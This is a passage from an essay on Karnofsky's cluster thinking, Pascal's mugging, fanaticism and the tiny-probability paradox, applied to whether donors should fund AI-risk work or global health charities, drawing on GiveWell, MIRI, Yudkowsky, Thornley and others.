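A later commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suspected that much of this reasoning was a way to defend global health work. Its supporters had once said that it had the highest expected value, but they began to stress other reasons after longtermists, who give priority to effects on the far future, said the same of their own projects. The commenter added that this didn't make the supporters wrong, and that longtermists had not yet built an equally broad case. The suspicion only partly fits Karnofsky, who wrote in 2014 that he had long considered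 reducing global catastrophic risks a promising cause. GiveWell was then looking into it alongside animal welfare and intellectual property reform.

### Who sets the weights

Someone has to judge how robust each argument is, and Karnofsky admits that he hasn't defined robustness precisely. He also finds it hard to explain which outside views he is using and how much each one counts. When an intelligent cluster thinker defends a decision with one unconvincing reason, Karnofsky sometimes suspects that the person is weighing many considerations but can name only one.

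Helen Toner, another commenter on GiveWell's essay, pointed out that this looks a lot like rationalization. People who rationalize also answer each refutation with a new argument, however much the old one mattered to them. Beckstead worried about doing this himself. If he has ten arguments and a critic refutes one, he can say that nine remain, and few critics have the patience to address several at once. He suggested that cluster thinkers recheck their other arguments whenever one fails.

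Karnofsky replied that he often mistakes sound judgment for rationalization and the reverse, so he gives a person's view intermediate weight until he knows more. He added that sequence thinkers can rationalize too. They have to guess many of their most important numbers, and they often seem able to reach whatever conclusion they want. But their guesses are visible, so a critic can challenge them one by one. Cluster thinkers would have to write down their weights before hearing objections to get the same protection.

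A better answer to the charge would give an independent reason for limiting complicated arguments. Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) offer the most developed one in *Heuristics for clueless agents*. They start from the problem that almost any choice might affect the far future, usually in ways we can't foresee. If getting up early has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of preventing a catastrophe and sleeping in has a 10⁻¹⁴ chance of preventing a similar one, someone who maximizes expected value should sleep in, but people can't tell such probabilities apart.

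Thorstad and Mogensen therefore ask how people should make decisions, which they distinguish from what people should do. If an investor buys the best available stock because voices in his head told him to, he has made the right choice in an irrational way.

They recommend heuristics, which apply a simple rule to part of the available information. Someone who has heard of only one of two tennis players, for example, can predict the winner quite well by choosing the familiar name. Heuristics save effort, and they can also be more accurate than complicated models. The reason is that a model's expected error has three parts:

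expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

Irreducible error comes from noise in the data. Bias is consistent error in one direction, and variance is how much a model's answers would change if someone fitted it to new data. Adding information usually reduces bias but increases variance. A model that predicts how long a car will last from its make and design may get worse if it also includes the driver's weight, because it starts to fit chance patterns in the sample. Models of the far future are especially vulnerable to this problem because they need many variables and assumptions, their inputs are often estimates, and nobody can test their predictions.

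This gives cluster thinkers a principled reason to distrust elaborate models, but Thorstad and Mogensen don't think everyone should ignore them. Someone deciding whether to get out of bed should choose quickly and consider only the short term. Someone with $500 to donate should hand the decision to a larger organization or make a rough comparison. Someone with $1 billion should gather a lot of evidence and build detailed models of long-term effects. So their argument offers the least support for ignoring such models when a decision matters most.

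Thorstad and Mogensen treat it as fairly clear which procedure suits each of the three cases, but DiGiovanni considers such judgments extremely unreliable when the aim is to improve the long-run future. He also thinks the trade-off between bias and variance is irrelevant if the problem is that a model leaves out considerations nobody has thought of. The objection is hard to answer because the lack of tests that makes complicated models suspect also prevents anyone from showing that simple rules do better. This gives little support to sequence thinking, since its models haven't passed any tests either.

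### Tiny probabilities that nobody doubts

Even perfectly chosen weights wouldn't settle whether the cap is an answer to fanaticism. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) proves that every theory for ranking gambles must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers a series of swaps, each multiplying the prize by ten and lowering the chance of getting it by 0.1 percent.

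| Swaps | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 700 | 10⁷⁰⁰ | about 0.5 |
| 7,000 | 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ | about 0.0009 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 10⁻²¹ |

Each swap looks favorable, but someone who accepts all 50,000 will almost certainly die that night. A reckless theory, which is nearly the same as a fanatical one, recommends accepting them all. A timid theory allows the person to stop at some point, and so to refuse a prize, however large, because it is very slightly less likely. On a non-transitive theory, each ticket can be better than the one before it even though the last is no better than the first.

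Timidity has odd consequences. Suppose value levels off, so that 10¹⁰ happy years are almost as good as any larger number. One coin flip gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. A timid theory can rank the first flip higher because it avoids the extra second of misery. Recklessness has problems too, because under weak assumptions a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward.

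Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. He distrusts the intuition against it because people are bad at handling small probabilities. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. He also defends Scale Independence, the principle that if one gamble is at least as good as another, it remains so when every payoff in both is multiplied by the same positive number. Someone who accepts this principle and rejects fanaticism must say that a tiny benefit is sometimes at least as good as an astronomical one that is imperceptibly less likely.

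Cluster thinking doesn't avoid the trilemma. If the devil's probabilities are reliable, the cap does not apply. Karnofsky's willingness to pay $1 for a robust 10/N chance of saving N lives puts him close to the reckless side. As N grows, his chance of saving anyone shrinks toward zero. If he would still pay however large N became, Scale Independence would commit him to giving up any finite good, not just a dollar, for a tiny chance of a large enough payoff. He says an upper limit on value may be appropriate, but with such a limit he would have to stop paying once N became large enough.

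The cap also differs from the common proposal to ignore probabilities below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas point out that with a threshold of 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough prize could still outweigh any certain benefit. Karnofsky doesn't need a threshold, because he asks how well supported a probability is rather than how small it is.

This may explain part of why fanaticism seems absurd. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that people who object to extreme long shots may be worrying about unreliable evidence, trickery or hallucination, and that accepting such bets might be reasonable when none of these is a concern. A cluster thinker can refuse the mugger because of those worries without having to refuse a bet whose tiny probability is not in doubt.

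But the devil could also bargain over evidence. Suppose each new ticket promises ten times as much as the last, on slightly weaker evidence. A cluster thinker who accepts every swap ends up paying the mugger. To avoid that, she must at some point refuse a swap because the evidence is slightly weaker, however large the new payoff. This is a form of timidity about evidence. It is harder to show that it is unreasonable, because Beckstead and Thomas could build their chain from equal steps in probability, and nobody has a comparable scale for the robustness of evidence. Without one, she also can't say in advance which swap she would refuse.

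## How much of the case for AI risk the limit touches

Karnofsky's best-known criticism of an AI-risk charity, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), relied very little on the weight cap. GiveWell (2010) had already written that AI brought "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but it didn't consider the Institute, which later became MIRI, a strong opportunity for donors. Karnofsky (2012) explained why.

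The Institute wanted to work out how to give a superhuman AI a "Friendly" goal, one that would be good for humanity if the AI pursued it. Karnofsky put the chance that such an AI would lead to catastrophe above 90 percent, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He thought the Institute had neglected a safer kind of AI, a "tool" that works out options and displays them, as Google Maps does, without acting on them. He also thought it more than 90 percent likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless or unimportant, and he doubted that the staff were competent enough for the job.

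None of these objections depends on the size of the future. Karnofsky wrote that if people had raised only the other, more familiar doubts about the Institute's scenario, he would have found the scenario likely enough to justify investment.

The limit appears near the end of the post. Supporters had told Karnofsky that the Institute's goal was important enough to deserve money even if its arguments were weak and its chance of success was tiny. He called this a form of Pascal's mugging. He also described reducing the risk of global catastrophes, including human extinction, as a relatively high-potential cause and advised donors who cared about it to set money aside for other organizations.

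He made the same distinction a year later in his reply to Kaas. He wrote that the possibility of a vast benefit neither disqualifies a charity nor shows that it is a good one, and that donors should support an existential-risk charity if it makes a strong overall case that its work is likely to have an effect.

### If bednets also shape the future

Karnofsky's other reply to the astronomical-stakes argument does not need a cap. In *The Moral Value of the Far Future*, Karnofsky (2014) accepts that most of the good people do may come from effects on future generations. He finds no obvious flaw in Bostrom's calculation but gives it limited weight because it depends on speculative predictions about the distant future. He argues that even someone who fully accepted the calculation could reasonably donate to GiveWell's recommended health charities, because saving lives now has the flow-through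 effects that Beckstead had pointed out.

A little algebra, which goes beyond Karnofsky's essay, shows what this reply achieves. Suppose an AI-risk project does an amount of direct good *a* and raises the chance of a good future by *p*. A bednet program with the same budget does direct good *b* and raises that chance by *q*. If the future has value *V*, then

value of the AI project / value of the bednets = (a + pV) / (b + qV)

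This ratio grows without limit as *V* grows if *q* is zero, but if *q* is above zero it approaches *p*/*q*, and making the future larger hardly changes it. In that case, the donor needs to know how much better AI work is than bednets at improving the long-run future, which can't be worked out from the number of stars.

The ratio could still be enormous. In *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, Kaas estimates the value of searching for asteroids. Impacts like the one that killed the dinosaurs happen about once in 100 million years, so the risk is about one in a million per century. A search costing roughly $100 million ruled out an imminent impact of that size. By his rough calculation, each $10,000 spent saved, in expectation, one existing life and 10⁻¹⁰ of humanity's future.

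At the $1,000 per life that Kaas assumes, spending the same $10,000 on international aid would save ten lives. To match the asteroid search's benefit to the future, each life saved would have to raise the chance of a good future by 10⁻¹¹. At that rate, saving a billion lives would raise the chance by one percentage point, which is believable.

If Salamon is right that AI research saves eight existing lives per dollar, then on Kaas's assumptions $10,000 spent on it would secure 8 × 10⁻⁶ of the future. Aid could match this only if each life saved raised the chance of a good future by 8 × 10⁻⁷. Saving 1.25 million people would then turn certain ruin into certain success, which isn't believable. Flow-through effects can therefore close the gap between aid and the asteroid search, but not the gap between aid and AI research, unless Salamon's estimate is far too high.

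Karnofsky thinks aid has a substantial effect on the future, and he bases this on past successes. The people who developed the steam engine, or made small contributions to economic growth, greatly helped later generations while working on immediate problems. He knew of few comparable successes by people who acted on speculative arguments about the far future. But hardly anyone tried to reduce the risk of human extinction before the twentieth century, so there are few attempts to compare. The asteroid search is one attempt that achieved its goal.

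The flow-through effects of aid might also be harmful. Commenting on GiveWell's blog, Brian Tomasik pointed out that on Bostrom's reasoning it matters how good the future is and hardly matters how soon it arrives. Faster growth and better technology clearly help over the next few decades, but showing that they improve the far future takes a separate argument. A program that speeds up growth could do harm if that growth brings dangerous AI before anyone knows how to control it.

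Robin Hanson objected in the same discussion that if donors want a robust way to help future people, they can save their money for later. Karnofsky doubted that anyone could write instructions today that would still direct the money well in 100 years. He added that direct help compounds too, since a bednet is in part an investment in a child's later productivity.

### Which probability is small

People who call work on AI risk a Pascal's mugging may have any of three probabilities in mind: the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, the chance that people working on the problem can prevent it, or the chance that one donor or worker makes the difference. These probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude.

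Few people who work on AI risk think the chance of catastrophe is small. The blogger Ozy Brennan asked people in AI safety how likely humanity was to go extinct within ten years. The answers, reported in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* (2026), were figures such as 10, 20 or 50 percent, and sometimes 99. Nobody gave a tiny probability and appealed to the size of the future. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call human extinction the most likely result of rushing to build AI smarter than people (*So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*).

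Brennan's poll was informal, and people who aren't worried about AI rarely take jobs in AI safety. Brennan makes the same point and guesses that the risk is about 1 percent. Estimates that run from 1 to 99 percent aren't robust, but even the lowest is far higher than risks that people routinely guard against. Airlines train pilots for engine failures that happen about once in 400,000 flight hours, and astronomers watch for asteroids whose chance of ending civilization is around one in a million per century.

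Yudkowsky also refuses to defend AI-risk work by multiplying tiny probabilities by huge payoffs. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), he writes that anyone who plans a life around a one-in-10,000 chance of a huge payoff is almost certain to fail. He adds that if one danger has only a tiny chance of mattering, there should be another that is more likely and just as serious.

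But Yudkowsky also warns against inventing low probabilities as an excuse to do nothing. When the physicist Leo Szilard was trying to interest Enrico Fermi in nuclear chain reactions, Fermi called them a "remote possibility" and, when pressed, said 10 percent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi answered that 10 percent isn't remote if it means we may die of it. Yudkowsky sees no physical reason for a figure as low as Fermi's. He suspects Fermi would have named a number small enough to end the conversation if he had expected Rabi's answer.

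Yudkowsky tests any rule for such cases by asking whether it would doom a planet that really was in danger. The weight cap passes this test if people can find better evidence before the danger arrives. Physicists could do this for Fermi's question by measuring in a laboratory whether splitting uranium released enough neutrons for a chain reaction. The cap does worse if the first decisive evidence about an AI is the catastrophe. Karnofsky's policy of making limited bets on uncertain ideas helps in that case only if the bets are large enough to matter.

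### From the field to the individual

Salamon's talk included an estimate of the chance that work on AI risk saves humanity. Yudkowsky examined it in a 2013 comment, *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*. Before looking, he promised to disown the argument on MIRI's behalf if it relied on a probability of one in 2,000 or less. He found these figures:

- an 80 percent chance that someone eventually builds the AI in question
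- an 80 percent chance that it kills us if it has no safeguards
- a 40 percent chance that people manage to build safeguards
- a 30 percent chance that current work is the reason they manage

The product is a little under 8 percent, though Salamon gave it as 7 percent. Yudkowsky disagreed with some of the inputs but thought sane people act on chances like this all the time, for example when they found internet startups.

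The last figure is the hardest to support, because it requires that humanity would have failed without the current work. A critic in the same exchange replied that donors would need that much confidence in the particular organization they chose. Karnofsky had made a related complaint about MIRI's case for putting AI first among existential risks. He said it showed how much good a solution would do, but not how likely a donor was to help bring one about.

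Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, explains why a high risk of catastrophe isn't enough to rule out a Pascal's mugging. Suppose God will flip a coin to decide whether everyone goes to heaven or hell, and a stranger in an alley offers to make the coin land on heaven in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50 percent, but the offer is still a mugging because the stranger almost certainly can't affect the coin.

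Thornley believes that people who work on AI safety have a much better chance of making a difference. The situation is unsettled, and he thinks his readers are at most about four introductions away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. These connections show that influence is possible, but not how much of it anyone has. If each of four people has a one-in-ten chance of being persuaded and passing the message on, the message has a 1-in-10,000 chance of reaching the end of the chain, and it may change nothing even then.

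Replies to Thornley's post offer a stronger defense. One commenter notes that the argument is often about what governments or society should do, and society as a whole can clearly affect the risk. Another points out that many tiny contributions can add up to a large one. Yudkowsky had made the same point about donations to a large project that either succeeds or fails, where each extra dollar can account for only a tiny part of the probability of success. In *Not Every Inconvenient Conclusion Is A Pascal's Wager*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog agrees that each person's low odds of making a difference can't be a reason for everyone to ignore an important problem, and also thinks that anyone who dismisses a risk above about one in 10,000 as a mugging should reconsider.

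But contributions add up only if they have an effect. If the stranger in the alley is a fraud, handing over 10,000 more wallets will achieve nothing. If AI safety researchers have misunderstood the problem, their efforts could all fail. Some could make matters worse. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum observed that most people in the field seem to think some respected projects increase the risk, though they disagree about which ones. A cluster thinker can therefore accept that small contributions add up and still ask how robust the evidence is that the field reduces the risk at all.

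### Counting only people alive today

An example with made-up figures shows how much of the case survives without future generations. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 1 percent, as Brennan guesses, and that $10 billion of safety work would remove a tenth of that risk. There are about 8 billion people alive, and a good health charity saves a life for $5,000. The safety work then saves

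8 billion × 0.01 × 0.1 = 8 million lives in expectation

That is $1,250 per life, a quarter of what the health charity spends.

The full safety program has a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing extinction. A donor who gives $1,000 pays for one ten-millionth of it, and so has a one-in-10-billion chance of making the difference. That chance sounds Pascalian only because the donor pays for such a small part of the program. The donation still saves 0.8 lives in expectation, compared with 0.2 if it went to the health charity. Under a rule of ignoring every probability below one in a million, small donors would give nothing to a program that one rich donor could still fund.

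The result depends on the guess about effectiveness. The safety work does as well as the health charity if it removes 2.5 percent of the risk, and worse if it removes less. A single 95 percent discount barely mattered when the payoff was 10³⁰ lives, but now it raises the cost to $25,000 per life and reverses the decision. Evidence about whether safety research works, or whether the people doing it are competent, can therefore settle the comparison. Under the weight cap, the donor still shouldn't rely on the multiplication alone, but other considerations are no longer being weighed against an astronomical payoff.

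The numbers become astronomical again once the donor counts future generations. Bentham's Bulldog, who rejects the idea that people may ignore low probabilities, has also made that version of the argument. If there is a 0.01 percent chance that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people, then lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ creates 10²⁸ lives in expectation. The cap applies fully to this argument, as it does to Bostrom's figures.

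Brennan takes a position between these two. Brennan distrusts such calculations because people can't reason well about probabilities of one in a sextillion, and because the option that looks best is often the one whose value people have overestimated the most. That error can be larger for more speculative options. But Brennan thinks a 1 percent chance of extinction is an ordinary probability and justifies strict regulation of AI.

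### What the cap changes in practice

In a 2014 essay, Karnofsky gave several reasons for GiveWell's work on global catastrophic risks, which was then part of a project called GiveWell Labs. Philanthropy suits problems whose solutions benefit many people over a long time, and few other donors seemed to be working on these risks. He also gave some weight to the chance that a catastrophe would do lasting damage to the far future. But he didn't think anyone knew enough to call this the most important cause. Scientific research might matter more, and exploring several areas would make it easier to find opportunities nobody had yet imagined.

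The cap also affects which catastrophes a donor tries to prevent. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation on existential risk* (2014), Karnofsky told Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that he was interested in global catastrophic risks in general and didn't think it very important to separate out the existential ones. Muehlhauser replied that GiveWell's early investigations covered risks that "knowably don't matter" if most of the value is where he thought it was. A donor who judged AI risks only by their effects on the far future would concentrate on extinction and other permanent losses. A cluster thinker would have more reason to also fund protection against an AI disaster that killed millions but left humanity able to recover.

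GiveWell Labs later became Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky led as chief executive and left in April 2024. It is now called Coefficient Giving.

GiveWell still uses a form of cluster thinking for its health programs. Critics had urged it to model uncertainty in more detail, and one, Noah Haber, proposed ranking programs by a cautious estimate, such as the 20th percentile of possible results. GiveWell declined in December 2023. It planned to keep using its best guesses, check how sensitive they were, and spend more time on considerations outside the model, such as expert opinion and the track records of programs and the organizations that run them. It reasoned that more elaborate simulations capture only the uncertainty in a model's inputs and can't show that the model itself is wrong. It admitted that it hadn't worked out how much weight to give the outside considerations.

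GiveWell's uncertainty is modest compared with the uncertainty about AI. In an illustration for a bednet campaign in Uganda, it estimated that the nets did 18 times as much good as giving people cash, with a middle range of 7 to 27 times, so the top of the range is about four times the bottom. Brennan and Brennan's respondents differ by a factor of up to 99 about the risk from AI, and that doesn't include uncertainty about how much safety work reduces the risk.

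People who work on AI risk have also begun to use cluster thinking to argue for doing more. One participant at an effective altruism conference kept hearing that a policy or technical success would be worthless unless people also achieved something much harder. The participant thought this was sequence thinking, and argued that the easier success could matter a great deal even if the harder goal was never achieved.

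A critic replied that a sequence thinker can add that possibility to the model, and that the term was drifting away from what Karnofsky meant. The critic is right by Karnofsky's definition, because the two methods differ in how they combine models, whereas leaving out a way to succeed is a mistake within one model. The participant answered that sequence thinkers are prone to this mistake because they rely on simple models with too few causal connections. Yudkowsky had similarly complained about people who list everything that must go right for a plan to work but forget the other ways it could succeed, though he didn't blame sequence thinking.
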